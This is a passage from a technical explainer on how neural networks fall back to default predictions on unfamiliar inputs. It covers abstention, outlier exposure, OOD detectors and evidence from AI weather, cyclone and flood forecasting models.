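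In the earlier example, where 90% of scans are healthy, the constant is 0.5 for "healthy", −3.5 for "tumour" and 0 for abstaining. The system would therefore call an unreadable scan healthy. Under these rewards, that is the right choice if unreadable scans have the usual mix of labels, because it earns 0.5 points on average. If half of them show tumours, it loses 1.5 points on average. Engineers have the least reason to assume the usual mix when inputs are unusual.

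A classifier with an 80% threshold has the same problem, because its default of 90% healthy is above the threshold. It gives the same output for an unreadable scan as for a clear scan of a patient who has a 90% chance of being healthy. No rule that uses only this output can treat the two scans differently. An engineer can change the output for both scans or make the two outputs differ.

The table shows how several designs would handle an unreadable scan after full reversion. For the two designs that use outliers, which are extra training images unlike any scan, it assumes equal numbers of outliers and scans.

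| Design | Default output | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 80% threshold | 90% healthy, 10% tumour | Answers "healthy" |
| Predicted rewards, highest reward | 0.5 healthy, −3.5 tumour, 0 abstain | Answers "healthy" |
| Inverse-frequency class weights, 80% threshold | 50% healthy, 50% tumour | Abstains |
| Outlier training towards an even split, 80% threshold | 70% healthy, 30% tumour | Abstains |
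| Extra class for outliers, top class | 45% healthy, 5% tumour, 50% neither | Abstains |
| Radial basis classifier, 80% threshold | 50% healthy, 50% tumour | Abstains |

### Changing the targets, rewards or weights

To make a safe action the default, an engineer first has to make it something the model can predict. Adding an "abstain" output to a cross-entropy classifier doesn't help if no training example has that label, because the constant prediction with the lowest loss then gives it 0% probability. If the network instead predicts the reward for each action and is trained with squared error, every training image gives a target of 0 for abstaining, so the network learns that output from all of them.

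A model abstains by default only when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is the share of the most common class. This threshold is 9 points for the scans and 19 points for a class with a 95% share. Rewarding a language model for abstaining shifts its default in much the same way.

A higher penalty also applies to familiar inputs. With a penalty of 9, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%, and with a penalty of 19, only when it is above 95%. To abstain by default, the system must therefore use a confidence threshold on every input that is higher than the share of the most common class. If an error actually does 4 points of harm, a system with a penalty of 9 declines a familiar scan with an 85% chance of being healthy, although answering would earn 0.25 points on average. Raising the penalty only for missed tumours limits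 these lost answers to scans that the system would have called healthy.

Class weights have a similar side effect. With inverse-frequency weights, a familiar scan with a 90% chance of being healthy gets the same 50/50 prediction that an unfamiliar scan gets by default, so the system would abstain on both. An engineer could correct the probabilities for the weights afterwards, but both predictions would then return to 90/10, and the system would no longer abstain on the unfamiliar scan.

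### Training on outliers

Outliers give the network examples of inputs on which it should be uncertain, so it can learn to treat an unreadable scan differently from a merely ambiguous one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a second term to cross-entropy:

average of −log P(y | x) over familiar images + β × average of KL(U ‖ P(y | x)) over outliers

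Here U is the uniform distribution over the classes, and β sets how much weight the outliers get. Up to an additive constant, the second term is the cross-entropy for a label spread evenly over all the classes, so the outliers act like extra training examples with that label.

If Q is the label marginal of the familiar images, the best constant prediction over both sets is (Q + βU)/(1 + β). For the scans, with β = 1, this gives 70% healthy and 30% tumour. For inputs that the network identifies as outliers, the target is an even split.

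Lee and colleagues trained one network on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, and another on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers. They set a threshold so that 95% of familiar images had a top probability above it. The table shows how many unfamiliar images fell below it.

| Unfamiliar images | House-number network, cross-entropy | With outliers | CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy | With outliers |
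|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training outliers | 47.4% | 99.9% | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| Photographs of 200 kinds of object | 49.0% | 100% | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| Scenes | 46.3% | 100% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 56.1% | 100% | 2.8% | 3.3% |

Accuracy on familiar images rose slightly in both cases, from 93.8% to 94.2% and from 80.1% to 80.6%. But the protection extended to other kinds of image only for the house-number network. Its outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, which are varied, and any photograph of an object or a scene has more in common with them than with a house number. Training with house numbers as outliers made the CIFAR-10 network uncertain only about house numbers. Lee and colleagues had also used 1,000 images of each unfamiliar kind to tune the training settings, so the kinds not used as outliers were not entirely new.

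To fix this, they trained a second network to generate outliers near the edge of the training data. This needed no outside images and raised the share of scenes that the CIFAR-10 network detected from 14.0% to 39.1%. They illustrated the idea with two clusters of points on a plane. Training with a hundred outliers scattered over a large square left the classifier overconfident close to the clusters, but putting a hundred in a smaller square around the clusters made it uncertain everywhere outside the clusters.

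Hein and colleagues used random noise as outliers, reasoning that this required no assumptions about the images a system will meet. In their basic method, half of every training batch was noise, and the loss penalized the network's top probability on those noise images. A stricter version searched near each noise image for the variant that the network classified most confidently, and trained on that. The table gives the average top probability of their CIFAR-10 networks.

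| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Noise, worst nearby variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11% |

The error rate on familiar photographs was 8.9% with ordinary training and with training on noise, and 8.4% with the stricter version. Both methods produced the intended default on noise, an even 10% for each class, and made the network much less certain about images of house numbers. Neither affected its certainty about CIFAR-100 photographs, which look like the training images but show other objects. Only the stricter version withstood a search for noise images that the network would classify with confidence.

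The stricter version also helped with overbright noise, which Hein and colleagues made by scaling up noise images and clipping the pixel values. The share of these images given a top probability above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but only to 50.2% for the house-number network. Without clipping, scaling could still make every network confident.

A larger and more varied set of outliers should cover more of what a system might meet. This approach, usually called outlier exposure, relies on big collections of real images. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions between the training classes and similar ones, and that accommodating many kinds of outlier can lower accuracy on familiar images. In driving, developers use stand-ins for unexpected objects on the road. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*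 (2025) warns that networks may overfit to these stand-ins and finds little research on how to choose them.

Training on outliers does not solve the problem, even when they come from the same collection as the familiar images. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes for training and 800 others as outliers. At a threshold that 95% of familiar images passed, 69% of unfamiliar test images passed too. The paper's method, RecOE, lowered this to 64% and raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.9%, but AUROC, which averages performance over all thresholds, fell from 85.8% to 80.8%.

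### A class for everything else

An engineer can also add a class for outliers, often called a reject or background class, instead of spreading each outlier's label over the existing classes. The best constant prediction then gives that class a probability equal to its share of the training examples. If half of them are outliers, the default for the scans is 45% healthy, 5% tumour and 50% neither, so even a rule that picks the most probable class will abstain. If outliers make up less than about 47% of the examples, "healthy" remains the most probable class at full reversion, although the network may still reject inputs that resemble the outliers.

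*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that a reject class and outlier exposure rely on the same two quantities. One is the probability s that an input comes from the training distribution and not from the outliers. The other is the probability pₖ of each class, given that the input comes from the training distribution. With K classes and β = 1, the best predictions are

outlier exposure: s pₖ + (1 − s)/K for class k

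reject class: s pₖ for class k, and 1 − s for "none of these"

For example, suppose an image has a 50% chance of being an outlier and a 50% chance of being a cat. With ten classes, a model trained with outlier exposure gives "cat" 55%, and a model with a reject class gives "cat" and "none of these" 50% each. At an 80% threshold, both models would abstain.

The formulas also show that both methods can make the system decline more familiar inputs. If some outliers resemble cats, for example, s is lower for real cats too. s is well defined only where there are scans or outliers. On an input unlike either set, the network extrapolates s as it would any other output, and nothing in the training loss makes the result low.

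In the 2022 paper, a plain yes-or-no classifier for s was already a strong detector when it shared a network with the main classifier. An engineer who has good outliers may therefore gain more from keeping s as a separate output than from mixing it into the class probabilities, because the decision rule can then treat an ambiguous familiar input differently from an unfamiliar one.

### Outputs that depend on distance

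Methods that measure how far an input is from the training data don't need outlier examples. With an 80% confidence threshold, a radial basis classifier abstains far from the training data regardless of the label marginal, because its default is an even split between labels. *TrustMix* also gives regression networks a fixed default. Hein and colleagues described proving a comparable guarantee for some class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

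Using distances inside a network does not guarantee this default. In the prototype loss that Genç and colleagues tested, a class's logit is minus the squared distance to that class's prototype, multiplied by a setting τ. With prototypes at 0 and 2 on a line and τ = 0.1, an input at 1, halfway between them, gives each class 50%. At −10, the squared distances are 100 and 144, so the logits differ by 4.4 and the nearer class gets 98.8%. At −100, it gets practically 100%. Confidence grows because softmax uses only the difference between the two squared distances, which increases as the input moves away. The radial basis classifier avoids this growing confidence because its logits approach zero far from the prototypes.

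The decision rule can instead use the distance to the nearest training example directly. Genç and colleagues did this with networks trained on triplet loss, but accuracy on familiar images fell.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Prototype loss | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.1% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 86.7% | 86.1% | 68.1% |

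Useful triplets may become harder to form when there are many classes. Prototype loss kept its accuracy but did not detect unfamiliar images better than cross-entropy on either of the larger datasets.

A network's prediction error can also measure how far an input is from the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to the reward models used in training language models. A student network learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network, whose weights are random and fixed, on familiar data. The student's error is usually larger on unfamiliar answers, so the method uses that error to lower the reward model's scores for them. The default for an unfamiliar answer is then a low score, regardless of the average score in training.

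The paper analyses the method for a linear student and a linear teacher. If all the training data lie in some subspace, the student learns to match the teacher exactly there, and any remaining error comes from the part of an input outside the subspace. Suppose every training input used only the first of two features. The student would then make no error on a new input that also used only the first feature, even if its value were a thousand times larger than any in training, and inputs that large are the kind that make a network's outputs grow. The result may not carry over to nonlinear networks, but it shows that an error score can miss an extreme input.

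### A separate detector

Many systems leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector to screen its inputs. They act on the classifier's output only for inputs that pass, and can send the rest to a person. Training does not change, so the classifier's own accuracy doesn't suffer. However, the detector also rejects 5% of familiar inputs at the threshold researchers commonly report.

Most detectors for images still compute their score from the classifier's probabilities or internal features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cannot work reliably. High entropy indicates that the classifier is unsure which class to choose, which can happen with an ambiguous image of something familiar. An image of something new can also have the features that separate the known classes, and so get a confident label.

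In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The same limit applies to any distance-based default that uses features learned for classification.

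Li and colleagues tested whether poor detection comes from information missing in the features or from a poor choice of score. They trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar ImageNet features, and even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder test sets. They also found that keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions differed from one set of unfamiliar images to another, so an engineer cannot choose them without knowing which kinds of unfamiliar images the system will encounter.

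Their argument is about whether an input comes from the training distribution, but a system that acts must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. An unfamiliar input can still be easy to label, like the dog in a raincoat. For finding errors on familiar images, confidence works better than distance. In Gogulapati's test, the top probability separated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 92.3%, compared with 82.2% for the distance to the predicted class's average features. Combining both scores with entropy lowered the AUROC to 88.1%. The test used one network, one training run and a deliberately simple distance, so better distance scores might do more.

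A detector that works well on one kind of image can fail on another. *SABRE* (2026) compared detectors on natural photographs and on images of human tissue, all using the same pretrained network. Confidence-based detectors were among the best on photographs, but their AUROC fell below 50% on tissue. They rated ordinary tissue as more unusual than the real outliers, so a system using them would have sent the familiar images to a person and answered the unfamiliar ones. Detectors that estimate the density of training data around an input stayed reliable. An engineer therefore has to test a detector on the kind of data it will be used on.

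Detectors can also check a whole batch of inputs at once, which shows whether the data have changed but not which inputs to decline. Nguyen and colleagues point out that batch tests that use only the inputs raise alarms over harmless shifts. Their detector for tabular models tests for shifts that harm accuracy, and it matched or beat 15 alternatives on those shifts. It compares each new batch with K batches of familiar data, and the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen alarm rate. With 99 familiar batches and an alarm rate of 5%, the chance is at most 6%.

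This guarantee requires the engineer to fix the detector's settings in advance. In their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tuned the learning rate on data they knew to be shifted, so the guarantee does not cover those results. They also prove that the detector will flag a severe enough shift, but the proof requires a condition that did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they estimated it.

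After an alarm, a team may want to adapt the model instead of declining inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including further training on the new, unlabelled inputs to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. This can restore accuracy when the labels are still recognisable. But lowering entropy moves predictions away from an even split, so on inputs the model cannot use, this training would remove the uncertainty that a threshold relies on.

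The default still matters with a detector, because some unfamiliar inputs will get past it. If a detector catches 90 of 100 unreadable scans, the other ten still reach the classifier. If the classifier reverts fully to a default of 90% healthy and its threshold for labeling a scan is 80%, it would label all ten healthy. If outlier training had moved the default to 70%, it would decline to label them.

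## Deployed systems where the default changes the outcome

Weather services now issue forecasts from neural networks every day. Some of these forecasts are too mild when the weather is extreme. The networks may be reverting to the best constant prediction because the weather is unfamiliar, but training on squared error can also produce mild forecasts for familiar inputs. Researchers disagree about how much of the mildness comes from unfamiliar weather.

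### Averaging over ambiguity

Suppose a driving network is trained with squared error to predict the steering angles of human drivers. When a lorry blocks the middle of the road, half the drivers steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right. The output that minimizes squared error is the mean, 0 degrees, which steers the car into the lorry. More examples would not help, because the scene is already common in the training data and the network has learned this mean exactly.

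If the network reverted instead, it would output the average angle over the whole training set. On mostly straight roads that is also about 0 degrees, so we could not tell the cause from the crash alone. If the training drives were on a circular track where the average angle was 5 degrees left, reversion would give 5 degrees left, while averaging the drivers' choices would still give 0.

A medical risk score can be ambiguous in the same way as the output for the unreadable scan in the previous section. If 1 in 100 training patients has a disease, a network trained with cross-entropy could predict a 1% risk because it has reverted to the training average or because the patient's symptoms carry that risk. If the hospital orders further tests only when the predicted risk is above 5%, it orders none for a patient whose unusual record makes the network revert. If the network reverted on 1,000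 unusual patients from a clinic where 20% have the disease, the hospital would miss 200 cases.

### Smoothing in daily forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two versions of its neural network, AIFS, alongside its physics-based models. AIFS Single gives one forecast and was trained to minimize squared error (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). AIFS ENS gives 51 forecasts and went into operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF trained it with a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that Lang, Alexe and colleagues adapted for small ensembles in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024).

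Squared error favours smooth forecasts because a misplaced storm incurs a "double penalty", as *AIFS-CRPS* explains. Suppose a wind of 20 metres per second will hit one of two towns, with equal chances, and the other will stay calm. A forecast of 20 for one town and 0 for the other has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 800 if it is wrong, or 400 on average. A forecast of 10 for both towns always has a total squared error of 200, although neither town will have that wind. Under CRPS, where lower is better, an ensemble with one member for each outcome scores 10 in total, while an ensemble whose members all forecast 10 for both towns scores 20.

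Lang and Magnusson (2025) report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that training on CRPS produces forecasts with realistic variability. AIFS ENS improved on the physics ensemble by up to 25% for conditions above the surface, but the physics ensemble was better at forecasting wind at weather stations. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of precipitation in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles underestimated the peak, AIFS ENS by more. Lang and Magnusson suggest that one likely factor is AIFS ENS's coarser grid, which is about 30 km against 9 km. A value on a coarse grid represents a wide area, and changing the loss does not restore a local peak.

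Models average over more possible outcomes the further ahead they forecast. Today's weather is little help in predicting the exact wind ten days from now, so the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is close to the average for the place and season. A prediction can therefore approach a constant even when today's weather is ordinary.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) counted how often three AI models forecast record wind over land in 2020 and compared the models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast. A record was any value above the 1979–2019 maximum for that place and calendar month.

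| Model | 2 days ahead | 5 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 4,438 | 4,533 | 4,681 |
| GraphCast | 1,210 | 810 | 681 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1,344 | 1,369 | 1,452 |
| FuXi | 1,096 | 795 | 38 |

FuXi forecast almost no record winds ten days ahead, as one would expect from averaging. Pangu-Weather still forecast them, so the effect depends on the model.

### Record heat, cold and wind

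Most of the evidence that AI models fail on unprecedented weather comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They tested the same three AI models on 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records from 2020, counting each place and time separately. The AI models mostly beat HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors on records at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and the shortfall grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in the training data.

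Van Velthoven and colleagues show that even a perfect forecast of the mean would also fall further short on hotter days. Suppose the available information supports a normal distribution for tomorrow's temperature, with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The best forecast under squared error is 38°C. Over many such days its errors average zero, but on the days that turn out hottest it is too low.

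| Days kept for the test | Share of days | Average temperature | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0°C | 0.0°C |
| Above 40°C | 16% | 41.1°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 42°C | 2.3% | 42.7°C | 4.7°C |
| Above 44°C | 0.13% | 44.6°C | 6.6°C |

The shortfall also grows almost linearly, by 1.7 or 1.8°C for each 2°C rise in the cut-off, even though nothing caps this forecast. A growing shortfall alone therefore doesn't establish a failure to extrapolate. Real tests pool many places and days with different distributions, so they won't necessarily follow the same curve.

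This selection effect doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the same distribution, it would average 38°C on the days that turned out hottest, with larger errors than the mean forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that HRES scores well on records because a single physical run does not shrink towards the mean. But they also found that HRES predicted higher temperatures than the physics ensemble's average on more than 80% of heat records, and a random draw would do so only about half the time. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as its finer grid or a closer match to the data used to judge it.

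The measured errors depend heavily on which data the forecasts are compared with. ERA5, which supplied most of the AI models' training data, is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics model. HRES-fc0 is the estimate of current weather from which each HRES run starts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and those of HRES against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured every model against both, on a coarser grid. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of forecasts two days ahead, for records identified in ERA5.

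| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES-fc0 | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

HRES beats the three AI models on heat by 0.87 to 1.42 when they are scored against separate references, but loses to all three when ERA5 is the only reference. Using separate references also reduces much of the selection effect against HRES, because only 2,548 of the 7,754 heat records in ERA5 were also records in HRES-fc0. HRES also beat a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 when Zhang and colleagues scored both against HRES-fc0, which supports their case.

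The wind result is more robust because HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records regardless of which reference was used to identify the records or measure the errors. Averaging could explain this, since strong winds are often confined to small areas that are easy to misplace, but neither study isolates the cause.

None of these results looks like full reversion to the monthly average. A heat record is usually many degrees above that average, so a model that predicted the average would miss by far more than 1.4°C.

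### Ensembles and the chance of a record

Even a perfectly accurate mean forecast can lead to the wrong decision. In the 38°C example, a service that issues a heat warning whenever the mean forecast exceeds 40°C would not issue one, although the chance of exceeding 40°C is 16%. A service that warns when that chance reaches 10% would issue a warning, but it needs a forecast of the whole distribution.

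For one place and month, the best constant prediction under CRPS is the distribution of past temperatures there. This distribution gives a new record zero probability, because no past temperature exceeded the current record. An ensemble that reverted completely to this distribution would therefore never forecast a record.

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles on heat over land during 2022. WeatherNext 2, also called FGN, is trained on CRPS. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a forecast in steps. The table compares them with ECMWF's physics ensemble on record heat, meaning temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum. The Brier score measures the error in the probabilities each ensemble gave to these records three days ahead.

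| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Records hotter than every member | Observed records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

Both AI ensembles forecast records about as often as records occurred, so they did not fully revert on these events. When checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the ranking was the same but the gap was smaller. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of station records entirely, and the physics ensemble missed 62–63%.

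Some of these records were probably not new to WeatherNext 2, whose training data ran to 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold to the 1979–2021 maximum, then moved it beyond that in steps scaled to the year-to-year variation in each place's monthly extremes. They used a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the threshold. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics ensemble on heat at the 1979–2021 maximum, and 55–62% better two standard deviations beyond it.

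A score like this can reward reversion. A forecast that gives a record no chance gets a perfect tail score whenever no record occurs, which is nearly always. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage at the old heat record came from cases where no record occurred. On the records that occurred, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's, and 18% worse on the 28 most extreme. The physics ensemble's most extreme heat forecasts were also a weak benchmark, because it forecast such records 8.3 times as often as they occurred.

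The frequencies are better evidence against reversion, because WeatherNext 2 still forecast the deepest heat records 0.68 times as often as they happened. On the deepest cold records, its tail score for the events that occurred was 0.38, against 0.74 for the physics ensemble (lower is better).

A temperature that would be unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so the training data of a global network may already include it. Success on local records therefore doesn't show that the network can forecast weather unlike anything in its training data.

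### Cyclones stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) made strong tropical cyclones unfamiliar to an AI weather model by removing them from its training data. They trained one version of the model, FourCastNet, on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For another version, they left out every sample with a tropical sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 cyclone; lower pressure means a stronger storm. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones, with pressures below 970 hPa.

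The version trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones followed the early strengthening for about a day, but then its forecast storms strengthened much more slowly from near 988 hPa, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version weakened it. Sun and colleagues describe the model as relaxing towards intensities from its training data.

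The two versions performed differently because one was trained without the strong cyclones. The smaller training set does not explain the difference, because a third version that had just as many samples removed at random, but kept the strong cyclones, did about as well as the full one. Averaging over ambiguity does not explain it either, because the two versions had the same design and forecast the same storms.

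Even so, the forecasts stayed near the strongest storms in training, more like a boosted tree's default at the edge of its data than the best constant prediction. Under squared error, that constant would be the average pressure, around 1,010 hPa in the tropics, which means no cyclone. Sun and colleagues also added random noise to the training inputs to keep the forecasts stable. This may have helped make the forecasts too weak, because training on noisy inputs can lead a network to treat an unusually deep low as partly noise.

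Removing strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin hurt the forecasts much less. A version trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there, because it had learned from strong cyclones in other basins.

This failure would lead people in a storm's path to prepare for a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming. The forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023, one of the test storms, contained no sign that they were wrong.

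A probabilistic loss does not stop models from forecasting cyclone winds that are too weak. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN forecast cyclone positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and operational GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The researchers took the strongest wind in each ensemble member before averaging, so differences in storm position between members cannot have caused the shortfall.

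The training data are a more likely explanation. Both models trained on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, before fine-tuning on HRES-fc0, and their storms remained closer in strength to ERA5's. A network that reproduces labels with underestimated winds has not reverted, and changing the loss would not correct those labels. WeatherNext Cyclones also trains on a database of historical cyclones. It gains an average of a day or more of lead time over leading operational models on track, intensity and wind radii, according to the abstract in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*.

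FGN's storms were too weak, but their winds and pressures were physically consistent. Its strongest winds went with its lowest pressures almost as closely as in the reference (a rank correlation of −0.83 against −0.88), even though CRPS scores wind and pressure separately.

### Floods beyond a network's limit

Hydrologists often forecast river flow with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes weather data day by day and retains information from earlier days. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained one on 196 Swiss river catchments and tested it on artificial rainstorms of increasing intensity. It could not predict flows above a fixed limit, which was well below the largest flows in its training data.

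The limit follows from the design of each memory unit:

c = f·c₀ + i·g

h = o·tanh(c)

Here c₀ is yesterday's memory, c is today's, and h is the unit's output. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. A day's weather can therefore add at most 1 to the memory. If 100 mm of rain already makes i·g equal to 0.98, then 200 mm can add only 0.02 more. The tanh function also levels off, so h always lies between −1 and 1. Baste and colleagues credit Kratzert and colleagues with identifying the tanh limit, but conclude that the gates matter too.

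The forecast is a weighted sum of the unit outputs, each between −1 and 1, plus a bias. With three units, weights of 30, 20 and −10, and a bias of 5, the forecast can never exceed 5 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 65 mm a day, however much rain falls. If the highest flood alert requires a forecast of 80 mm a day, the system can never issue it.

This ceiling comes from the network's bounded design and would occur under any loss. Reversion would instead bring the forecast back down as the rain became more extreme, toward the average flow, which is the best constant prediction under squared error.

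The loss can still affect the ceiling's height, because training uses it to set the weights. Suppose the training set covers 20 years of daily flows in 196 catchments, about 1.4 million days. Underestimating one flood by 100 mm adds 10,000 to the total squared error but only 0.007 to the average, so a single flood does little to enlarge the weights. A loss that counted large floods more heavily might raise the ceiling without removing it.

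Combining an LSTM with a simple physical model of water storage can avoid the limit. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, found that such hybrids performed about as well as LSTMs overall but predicted higher flows in the most extreme cases. This also suggests that the architecture is the main cause of the limit.
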